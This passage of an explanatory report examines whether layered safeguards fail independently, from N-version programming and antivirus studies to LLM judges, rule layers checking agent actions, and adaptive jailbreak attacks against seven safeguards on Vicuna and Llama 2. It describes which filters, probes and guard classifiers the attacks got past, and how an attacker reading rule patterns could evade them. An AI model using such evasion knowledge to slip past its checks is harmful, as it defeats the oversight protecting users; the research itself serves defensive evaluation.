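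The statistical test cannot separate the effect of similar programmers from the effect of difficult inputs, and by Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, difficult inputs alone would be enough to produce correlation. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch most one-off mistakes and leave the shared ones behind. The NSA's products all go through certification tests first, so if this suggestion is right, certification could make each product better while increasing the proportion of remaining flaws that are shared.

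### The dispute over the experiment

The critics were mainly Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), who had helped propose N-version programming, and his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had studied a classroom exercise instead of the real method, because the student programmers had followed no prescribed development process, the testing was too light and the program was too small. They also said that UCLA's own experiments had given different results.

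*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* appeared nearly five years after Knight and Leveson first presented the work. It is angry in tone but mostly convincing. The programs were hardly careless work, since they failed on an average of 0.07 per cent of inputs, against 27 per cent in one of the UCLA experiments (although that one used only 100 inputs, which may have been chosen for difficulty). The students had tested their programs before the 200-case entry check. UCLA had used students too, and its program was also tiny by industrial standards, at 1,288 lines of Pascal against an average of 554 for Knight and Leveson's. The program by an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience failed on the same inputs as one by a Virginia student with none.

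The claim of different results rested on a count of identical faults in the code, of which UCLA's researchers found very few. But UCLA had not published an analysis of whether two programs failed on the same input, which is what matters in a voting system because it compares outputs. Knight and Leveson had seen programs fail together because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the code. They also noted that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left its programmers less room to differ.

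The best evidence in the reply is a second experiment, described in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt, of Eckhardt and Lee, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The group included John Kelly, one of the critics, and used a development method close to UCLA's.

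Some of the criticism still holds. All these programmers were students writing small programs, and nobody had run a controlled comparison of whether a stricter process reduces shared failures. Knight and Leveson also did not claim that extra versions are useless. In their data, a majority vote among three programs failed about 40 times in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the majority vote would have failed about once in a million.

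### Programs written by AI

Few people repeated the experiment because paying dozens of programmers to write the same program is expensive, but AI has made repeating it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original launch interceptor specification to five AI coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The systems used 23 models in total and wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-case entry test and were then run on a million random inputs.

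More than half of these programs, 27, never failed. But two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main cause was a single geometrical mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions require the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle through all three. These circles differ when the points form an obtuse triangle, because the smallest circle then has the longest side as its diameter and the third point lies inside it. The mistake appeared in programs from several coding systems and in all three languages.

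Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. A single program failed 387 times in a million on average, and a majority of three failed 131 times. They regard this as strong evidence for using several versions, but the averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting. One very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for over half of the single-program average, and any two better programs outvote it. The proportion with no failures rose only from 56 per cent of single programs to 68 per cent of groups. If programs had failed independently, groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures. No group failed more than 419 times, and programs within each language also failed together on 419 inputs, so most of the failures that remained after voting probably came from the circle mistake.

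*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. The researchers excluded problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests, then checked which other tests each remaining solution failed. In about two-thirds of pairs, the failures overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. The overlap was greater on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size.

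A majority vote among three solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 90 per cent, and a vote among five raised it to 91 per cent. These gains are 43 and 44 per cent of what would be expected if the solutions failed independently. The best pairing of models reached 97 per cent, but its stronger member, GPT-OSS, reached 98 per cent alone. A safeguard stack avoids this particular problem because any layer can block without a majority.

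Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty solutions. On one problem, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, yet most contained the same basic error of relying on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the grid's values were arranged. Two products can therefore look different in testing and still share a misunderstanding that some other input might expose in both.

### How much a different maker helped

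The two-vendor rule can work if products from different makers fail together less often than products from the same maker, by enough to justify the trouble, even if their failures are not independent. All three experiments contain evidence on this weaker condition.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program had an average of 11 shared failures in a million inputs across all 162 such pairs, compared with 15 for two programs from the same university. These averages are calculated from their tables of shared failures, as Knight and Leveson did not make the comparison themselves.

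| Experiment | Measure | Same source | Different sources | If failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Shared failures of an average pair, per million inputs | 15 (same university) | 11 (different universities) | 0.4 |
| Ron and colleagues | Pairs that failed on exactly the same inputs, out of those in which both programs ever failed | 65% (same coding system) | 55% (different coding systems) | Near 0% |
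| Nogueira and colleagues | Share of the predicted gain that a vote among three achieved | 27% (same model) | 44% (different models) | 100% |

Software from different sources did better in every study, but its failures were still far from independent. The sources are also imperfect stand-ins for manufacturers. Only two universities took part in the first experiment, and a few programs account for most of its shared failures, so the gap between 11 and 15 could be due to chance. In the third study, two different models could come from the same company. AI models from rival companies may have learned from much the same code, which is one reason Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, wants independence measured for each pair.

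The first row is more encouraging for a system like the NSA's, in which one sound layer is enough. A single program failed about 700 times in a million. On average, adding a second program removed more than 98 per cent of those failures if it came from the other university, and nearly 98 per cent if it came from the same one. Having a second program therefore mattered much more than which university it came from. If manufacturers are like universities in this respect, the NSA is right to let a single company argue that its two products differ enough.

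The averages include some bad pairs, though. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Adding the Irvine program to the Virginia one would therefore have prevented none of those failures. Adding the Virginia program to the Irvine one would have helped, because the Irvine program failed on 936 inputs and the Virginia program was right on 613 of those.

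These experiments are only partly comparable to encryption gateways. They used random inputs, while an attacker searches for inputs that work and then reuses them. Most wrong answers from a program are also useless to an attacker. Gateway flaws should also be very rare, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where failures must be extremely rare. The experiments are consistent with the NSA's modest claim that diversity makes it less likely that one vulnerability opens both layers, but they do not support the idea that two manufacturers' products fail independently.

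### Antivirus engines on the same files

Researchers can run competing antivirus engines on the same files and count what each one misses. Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009) did this in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, using 1,599 malicious Windows programs collected in 2008 by honeypots, which are computers set up to attract attacks. Every day for about a month, they sent each file to 32 engines through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many vendors' products. They tested only the part of each product that compares files with signatures of known malware.

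The best single engine missed 0.027 per cent of cases, counting each file on each day as one case. Of the 496 possible pairs, 163 did better than that engine, including 91 that caught everything. The other two-thirds did no better, although nearly all of them would presumably satisfy a two-vendor rule. In some pairs, one engine missed everything the other missed, so it added nothing.

Pairs of the best engines did much better than pairs of the worst. Of the 91 pairs drawn from the 14 best engines, 46 missed no cases, while 14 of the 15 pairs drawn from the six worst still missed more than 10 per cent. The NSA's requirement to certify each product before pairing it therefore looks sensible.

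In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the data without the six worst engines, which they thought no administrator would choose. A quarter of the remaining pairs and just over half of the groups of three caught everything. Every pair missed less than 1 per cent of cases, while the worst single engine missed between 1 and 10 per cent. A second engine also shortened the time a computer was exposed to new malware, because the user had to wait only for the faster vendor to write a signature.

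A later report, *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), estimated each file's difficulty from the share of engines that missed it. The ten best engines missed almost none of the easiest three-quarters of the files. But they missed a few files at least half the time, and some of those were as hard for them as for all 32 engines. Eckhardt and Lee warned about this pattern in their theory.

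Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the work with 922 files from August 2012 and 42 engines, and found broadly the same benefits. Of two products from one company, McAfee, one missed 0.01 per cent of cases and the other 0.22 per cent. The second also stopped detecting 43 files it had previously caught, while the first never stopped detecting a file it had caught. Products from one company can evidently behave quite differently, but these figures do not show how far their misses overlapped.

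Such lapses were common in the 2008 data too, where one engine stopped detecting 586 files at some point. A measurement of how two engines fail together can therefore go out of date with the next update. Retraining a classifier would have the same effect.

The antivirus figures probably overstate somewhat how much a second vendor would help with AI classifiers. A signature engine often misses a file because its vendor has not yet written the signature, and vendors write signatures for the same file at different times. A classifier has to judge prompts it has never seen, and a well-disguised prompt may be hard for every classifier. On the other hand, VirusTotal shares samples with all the vendors, which gives them a common source of knowledge, much as shared training data would.

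The 1,599 files were also less varied than they might seem. Of these, 1,054 appeared only once and were probably disguised variants of existing malware, and they fell into just 81 families. All the files were malicious, so none of these studies measured how many harmless files a second engine would block. An AI company would also need that figure to decide whether a second vendor's classifier was worth adding.

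## Tests of models from different vendors on the same cases

Researchers can test language models much as they tested antivirus engines, by running products from many vendors on the same cases and recording each one's mistakes. Most of these tests use exam questions or ask a model to compare two answers, so they are only indirect evidence of how well models block harmful requests. But many safety layers are language models, so mistakes that models from different companies share are likely to appear in safety layers too.

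### Models that choose the same wrong answer

The largest study of this kind is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which used results from two public leaderboards. One, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, had 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The other, Stanford University's HELM, had 71 models answering 14,042. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

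Each HELM question has three wrong answers, so two models guessing at random among them would agree a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong answers, the average pair agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random guesses.

Kim and colleagues then used a regression to separate the effects of company, architecture and accuracy. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a company raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models did. A buyer who picked the two most accurate models on HELM from different companies would probably still get a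 pair with unusually similar mistakes.

Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, would have satisfied a two-vendor rule, but pairing them would have been almost useless. They were both wrong on about 22 per cent of HELM questions, and on 99.9 per cent of those they chose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. Such close agreement suggests a common origin but does not prove one.

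These percentages cannot be converted into an error correlation φ for safety classifiers. A classifier that can only allow or block can get a harmful prompt wrong only by allowing it, so two classifiers that both miss the prompt always give the same wrong answer. The leaderboard results show that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, but not how often a harmful prompt would get past both classifiers.

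*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives an even higher figure for legal questions, where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. A safeguard stack can make better use of a single correct model than a vote, because any one layer can block.

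### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Two very accurate models will usually agree simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for this with a measure of the form

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement two models of the same accuracy would reach if they made their mistakes independently, so independent models score 0. The measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

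Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly with question difficulty, so the trend was not mainly due to accurate models getting only the hardest questions wrong. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which may mean that later stages of training make models more alike.

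They also had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models. The Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51 per cent right compared with the small Qwen model's 41 per cent.

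If safety judgements work the same way, an output filter would tend to be too lenient when its underlying model resembles the main model. This is plausible, but Goel and colleagues tested judgements of correctness rather than harm, and say they have not shown that similarity causes the leniency.

### How many votes a panel of judges is worth

Developers often ask several LLM judges for a verdict and take the majority view. Statisticians have a standard way of working out how much information such a panel contains. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ̄, the panel is worth

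k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine judges from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had said.

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The correlation was about 0.44 for judges from the same company and 0.39 for judges from different companies. However, the three most similar pairs were each made up of judges from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best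 judge from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.9 independent votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

People often disagree about such sentences, so some of the judges' errors were probably defensible. But this doesn't explain the whole result, because the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed. It was worth 2.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark in which judges pick the better of two responses.

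*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) covers newer models and includes a safety dataset. One comparison tested three judges from different companies (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) and three of Google's Gemini models on the same 400 RewardBench cases. The judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.56 and were worth 1.4 independent votes. The Gemini judges had an average correlation of 0.42 and were worth 1.6.

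The three-company panel was also more accurate, at 92 per cent against 87, and accurate models tend to share more of their errors, so the comparison doesn't show that buying from one company is better. Across all the pairs of leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was nearly the same between companies (0.42) as within Google (0.40).

The safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, contains pairs of responses and records which one is preferable. On 300 of these pairs, the errors of the judges from three companies had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.32 for the judges from Google. But the three-company panel was right only 71 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50. Some of its "errors" may be disagreements with the people who labelled the data, and models trained to follow similar norms would disagree with those people on the same cases. The 0.60 may therefore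 overstate how many blind spots the three models share.

Hossain and colleagues did find one nearly independent combination. When they paired a leading model with a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download), the average correlation on RewardBench was only 0.07. The models' unequal accuracy limits the correlation to about 0.5, but 0.07 is low even against that limit. However, the small models were right only 66 per cent of the time. Adding five of them to six leading models raised the panel's worth from 1.9 votes to 3.8, yet a majority vote of the whole panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok voting alone.

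For a safeguard stack, it is better to count the harmful cases that every layer misses than to count votes. The vote formula describes averaging, but a stack blocks a case when any layer flags it. For example, two judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 1.44 votes, but if each misses 10 per cent of harmful cases, together they miss as many as about 1.35 independent layers would.

### Different companies and joint misses

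Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, counted joint misses, though for false claims instead of harmful requests. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families and recorded how often two models both accepted a false claim as true. They measured acceptance in two ways, from each model's written answer and through probes on its activations.

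With one type of probe, choosing the two models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but joint acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Joint acceptance can rise when the correlation falls because it also depends on each model's own error rate. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a buyer would learn far more from testing the pair itself than from checking that the two models came from different families.

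Gorbett and colleagues also found that two probes jointly accepted 9.1 per cent of false claims, compared with 13.3 per cent for two written answers. The whole improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. Replacing two text-reading layers with two probes might therefore improve a developer's stack, but probably would not make it more diverse.

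The table collects the error correlations from the studies that compared both kinds of pair.

| Study | Task | Same company or family | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Picking the better response, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting claims, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Accepting or rejecting claims, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

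*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found equally small differences, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixture of benchmarks and 0.40 against 0.38 on a harder one. Using a different vendor therefore seems to lower the correlation by between 0 and 0.1. If two layers each miss 10 per cent of harmful cases, and changing vendor lowers φ from 0.4 to 0.3, the share of harmful cases that both miss falls from 4.6 to 3.7 per cent. That is a reasonable gain if the second vendor's product is just as good and costs no more, but independent layers would both miss only 1 per cent.

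Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often more than two layers fail together. In Chen's study, all 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3 per cent. The answer key may be wrong for some of the 17, which would make every model look wrong. But a few problems too hard for every model would have the same effect, and pairwise figures cannot reveal such problems. A developer with four layers should therefore count the cases that all four miss.

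Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may have in common: training data, model lineage, training procedure, surrounding tools, method of checking, and the standard they check against. By Ghanem's account, a different vendor ensures a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but the training data usually overlap. This may explain why changing vendor helps so little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found little diversity to exploit among models from 20 providers, which is consistent with Ghanem's account. If Ghanem is right, changing the method of checking should help more than changing the vendor.

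### Rules and judges on the same agent actions

Yang tested this on actual safety layers, which check an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database or publishing a password. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled as one a layer should allow, warn about or block. Of these, 560 were labelled "block".

The stack had one rule layer and four LLM judges. The rule layer consisted of 174 hand-written patterns from AgentTrust, a tool Yang had developed. The judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Yang removed the human-written description of each action before showing it to the judges, because the descriptions often revealed which actions were harmful.

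Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions, or 10.5 per cent. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about six in common, or 1.1 per cent of the actions. They had 29 in common, or 5.2 per cent.

The rule layer had a miss rate of 13.4 per cent, higher than that of either Opus or Haiku. If the rule layer and Opus missed actions independently, they would jointly miss 1.4 per cent; they jointly missed seven actions, or 1.3 per cent. Adding Haiku to Opus reduced the misses from 59 to 29, while adding the rule layer instead reduced them to seven.

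A fourth possible verdict, "review", refers the action to a person. It counts as a catch in the figures above but as a miss in Yang's strict count, because a deployed system may have nobody available to do the reviewing. GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the harmful actions, so its miss rate is 1.4 per cent if those count as catches and 9.8 per cent if they don't. Five of Yang's conclusions reversed between the two counts, and all five favoured GPT-5.5 when "review" counted as a catch.

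Haiku and Opus together are worth ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3 multiplication-equivalent layers. Yang reports each such score beside its floor, the score a pair would get if the weaker layer caught nothing new. The floor is

ln p_min / ln g

where p_min is the best layer's miss rate and g is, as before, the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates.

The results under the strict count were:

| Pair | Harmful actions both missed, of 560 | Multiplication-equivalent layers | Floor |
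|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 35 to 53 | 1.22 to 1.32 | 1.05 to 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and a Claude judge | 27 to 32 | 1.34 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| Rule layer and any judge | 7 to 14 | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |

Two judges were therefore worth between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, whoever made them, and a rule layer with a judge was worth about two.

The pairs with GPT-5.5 score slightly higher than the pairs of Claude judges, but the difference may not come from using two vendors. Yang had collected GPT-5.5's answers in much larger batches and had no record of which version had answered, when, or with what settings. Yang therefore tested another judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and recorded the model version on every call. On 431 of the harmful actions, DeepSeek paired with each of the other judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, almost the same as two Claude judges. The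 lowest score was for DeepSeek with GPT-5.5, although the two models come from different companies in different countries. DeepSeek with the rule layer was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

Manufacturer diversity would have been a poor guide to which of these layers fail independently. The two-vendor rule would accept a DeepSeek judge and a Claude judge as independent, although they share many of their misses. It would require special approval for a judge and a rule layer from the same company, although they would probably fail together much less often.

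### What one more layer catches

Yang also measured what a fourth layer would add to a stack of three judges. The four judges make four such stacks. Under the strict count, the rule layer caught 86 harmful actions across all four stacks that the three judges had missed, and the remaining judge caught 22. If "review" counts as a catch, the totals are 31 for the rule layer and 21 for the remaining judge, and 22 of the rule layer's 31 come from the one stack without GPT-5.5.

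A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it would add to the stack. Yang extended the rule layer with patterns for cloud services, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But at least one of three judges had already caught each action that the new patterns caught, so the stack was no better than before, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 per cent of harmful actions but still caught nine that the judges had let through.

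The rule layer also added false alarms. Of 246 harmless actions, the rule layer and the DeepSeek judge each flagged 17, with only six in common. Together they would have interrupted 28 harmless actions, or 11 per cent. The rule layer shared at most one false alarm with each of the other judges.

### How far Yang's results go

The main contrast, between two judges and a judge with a rule layer, held up when Yang collected the Claude answers again with fixed model versions. But this result doesn't show that the rule layer and the judges are independent. Under the test for independence that Yang set in advance, a layer's odds of missing an action should change by less than a factor of two depending on whether the other layer missed it. None of the four pairs of rule layer and judge passed. For the rule layer and GPT-5.5, which jointly missed only two actions when "review" counted as a catch,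 the data were compatible with anything from a threefold reduction in the odds to a tenfold increase. Yang found no correlation, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together either. Between 32 and 62 per cent of their excess joint misses, depending on the measure of difficulty, came from actions that were also hard for other layers. The rest may come from something the models have in common, or from difficulty the measure missed. The cause makes little difference to a buyer choosing between two existing judges, but it matters to a vendor who hopes to build a more independent one by changing the training data.

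The rule layer had an advantage on most of the test cases, because Yang's team had tuned it on one of the three sets of actions and patched it after seeing failures on another. It missed only about 6 per cent of harmful actions on each of those two sets, but 52.9 per cent on the third, which covered cloud systems and other unfamiliar areas. A layer that misses half of all harmful actions lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even if the two fail independently.

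The contrast was also weaker on another team's data. Yang ran the rule layer and three Claude judges on 558 risky pieces of code from the RedCode benchmark, and every layer missed most of them. On a scale where 0 is complete dependence and 1 is independence, pairs of a rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, and pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs with a rule layer again scored higher, but on Yang's own data they had scored 0.86 to 1.10. Hand-written rules are probably a good second layer when the people writing them know what to expect, and a much less reliable one otherwise.

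In these tests, nobody was trying to defeat the layers. An attacker who could read the 174 patterns could write an action that matched none of them, and would then only have to get past the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that once an attacker adapts separately to each layer, the layers no longer receive the same input, and the correlation no longer means the same thing.

The judges were general-purpose chat models following instructions, and Yang tested no classifier trained specifically for safety. Such a classifier is also a language model that has learned from examples, so its failures seem more likely to overlap with the judges' than with the rule layer's. But specialised training could also give it different weaknesses, and Yang's data can't settle the question.

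### An unrequested model version

While collecting the judges' answers, Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 12 of these cases the switch followed a refusal. In 36 the only sign of it was the model name returned with each answer, which Yang had happened to record. The switches affected 79 per cent of the harmful actions in the unfamiliar set but only 32 per cent of those in the set used for tuning the rules, and Yang does not claim to know why.

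Changing a model's version can greatly affect a single layer's results. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions. In a later run, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21, but it raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with four for Sonnet 5. Yang also delivered the tasks differently in the later run, which probably accounts for many of the extra false alarms. The relationship between layers was more stable. With the versions fixed, two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under the strict count, and a rule layer with a judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

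A CSfC customer can check which versions of its two products are installed, but a company that uses an LLM judge over the internet may not know which model is running. Unless the company records the model's name on every call, it can't tell whether it is using the same two layers it tested.

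## Tests of a safeguard stack under attack

Every test so far used harmful cases that didn't change in response to the layers, but a real attacker can try again after a refusal. Yang warns that even a pair that protects about as well as two independent layers can't be relied on to stop an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards, first one at a time and then together, using an automated attack that adapts to the safeguard it faces. They wanted to know whether the same harmful requests can get past each layer, whether two layers fail on the same prompt, and how much gets through the full stack.

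### Seven safeguards, tested singly

The safeguards protected two chatbots from 2023, Vicuna and Llama 2, each with about 7 billion parameters. The attack had to obtain help with 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark, and Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated it three times, which gave 300 attempts per safeguard. The safeguards were:

- a likelihood filter, which blocks text that a language model finds improbable,
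- a token-anomaly filter, which uses a simple statistic to look for unusual word fragments,
- two probes on the chatbot's activations, one early in the network and one in the middle,
- a guard classifier, which is a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters,
- a refusal prompt, which adds instructions encouraging the chatbot to refuse, and
- a perturbation layer, which gives the chatbot several slightly altered copies of the prompt and goes with the majority of its responses.

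The refusal prompt and the perturbation layer never block anything themselves. They change what the chatbot reads, and so what it writes.

The table shows the results for Vicuna. The last column shows refusals by either the safeguard or Vicuna on 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark matches to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | Success of the main attack | Success of a second attack | Harmless prompts refused |
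|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Perturbation layer | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Guard classifier | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The guard classifier provided nearly all the protection against the main attack. The perturbation layer helped somewhat, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. Success rates slightly above 74 per cent don't mean that a safeguard helped the attacker, because the attack had more tries against the protected versions.

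Some of these safeguards would have looked good in a test without an adaptive attacker. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in plain form, but none of the prompts that the attack had adapted. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt from a fixed attack, but none from the adaptive attack.

The second attack used a different method and typically tried 24 prompts per behaviour instead of 720. It was much weaker than the main attack against almost everything, but it got past the guard classifier 19 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for the main attack. The guard classifier was nearly useless against the second attack, which succeeded only 22 per cent of the time with no safeguard. The refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the main attack, cut the second attack's success rate to 7 per cent.

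A developer who had seen only the main attack would have kept the guard classifier and dropped the refusal prompt. Used together, the two might do well against both attacks, which is what Littlewood and Strigini meant by tailored diversity, but Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test them as a pair. The pair would also refuse many harmless prompts, because the refusal prompt alone made Vicuna refuse 39 per cent of them.

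A language model graded the answers, though imperfectly. One of the researchers labelled 618 of them, mostly ones that were hard for the model to grade, and judged more of them harmful than the automated graders had. Using those labels raised the measured attack success rate by at most 6 percentage points for any safeguard, far too little to explain the gap between 3 and 74 per cent.

### Whether the same behaviours get past each layer

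The attack involves chance, so it does not succeed on the same behaviours every time. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this variation by comparing the three runs against Vicuna with no safeguards, and found an average error correlation φ of 0.62 between runs. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore have a φ of about 0.62, and only a clearly higher figure would suggest that a pair shares a weakness of its own.

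The six safeguards other than the guard classifier make 15 pairs, with φ between 0.49 and 0.65. Five pairs were above 0.62, the highest by only 0.026. Comparisons between undefended runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66, so no pair exceeded the highest of them.

This shows that the experiment can't be used to attribute the shared failures to the particular pairing of safeguards. That is not very surprising when five of the six hardly affected the attack, because layers that stop nothing necessarily let the same behaviours through. The result does not show that the safeguards fail independently, since a φ of 0.6 is far from zero.

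The guard classifier's φ with each of the other layers was only 0.01 to 0.11, but that doesn't show that the layers failed independently. The guard classifier missed 3 per cent of cases and the likelihood filter missed 72 per cent, and with those miss rates φ can't exceed about 0.11. The pair's φ was at that ceiling, so the filter caught practically nothing that the guard classifier had missed. A buyer who chose the pair for its low φ would have gained almost nothing by adding the filter.

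Uncorrected figures can easily mislead. In a companion study on the same benchmark, *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026) found a φ between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs they could measure. They suspected that difficult cases explained most of the correlation, but they had run each attack only once, so they could not tell how much of it would have appeared without any safeguards.

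Case difficulty seems to be the main cause on Vicuna. Some behaviours are much easier than others to obtain from the unprotected chatbot. When Alotaibi and Ahmed allowed for this, the average φ of the 15 pairs fell by 71 per cent, from 0.585 to 0.171. By a second statistical method, difficulty accounted for 83 per cent. On Llama 2, the average fell by only 34 per cent, from 0.285 to 0.187.

The Llama 2 figure is less certain, because the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours when Llama 2 had no safeguards. With so few successes, φ can change a great deal if the attack's result changes on a few behaviours from one run to the next. φ ranged from 0.17 to 0.50 between undefended runs, which is too wide a range to judge any pair against.

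### The same prompt in front of every layer

In a deployed stack, one prompt has to get past all the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore tested every safeguard on all 800 final prompts from eight versions of the attack. One version targeted unprotected Vicuna, and each of the others targeted a different safeguard.

The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none of the 800 prompts. Their φ was exactly 1 for that reason alone, so it is not evidence that they share every weakness, as it normally would be. Each also had a φ of 1 when compared with having no safeguard. The token-anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle probe 30 and the guard classifier 786.

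Among the safeguards other than the guard classifier, prompts aimed at one safeguard succeeded against it 72 per cent of the time and against the others 70 per cent. These similar rates are weak evidence that one attack defeats many different defences, because most of these safeguards left the chatbot's answers unchanged, so the attack had almost nothing specific to adapt to.

With Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but harmful answers came through on almost the same prompts with the probe as without it (φ = 0.965), because Llama 2 would have refused nearly everything the probe blocked. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295 prompts but changed the outcome much more often.

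Block rates can therefore be a poor measure of what a safeguard adds. If two vendors each advertise that their classifier blocks 90 per cent of harmful prompts, a buyer still needs to know how many of the blocked prompts the main model would have answered.

### What gets through the assembled stack

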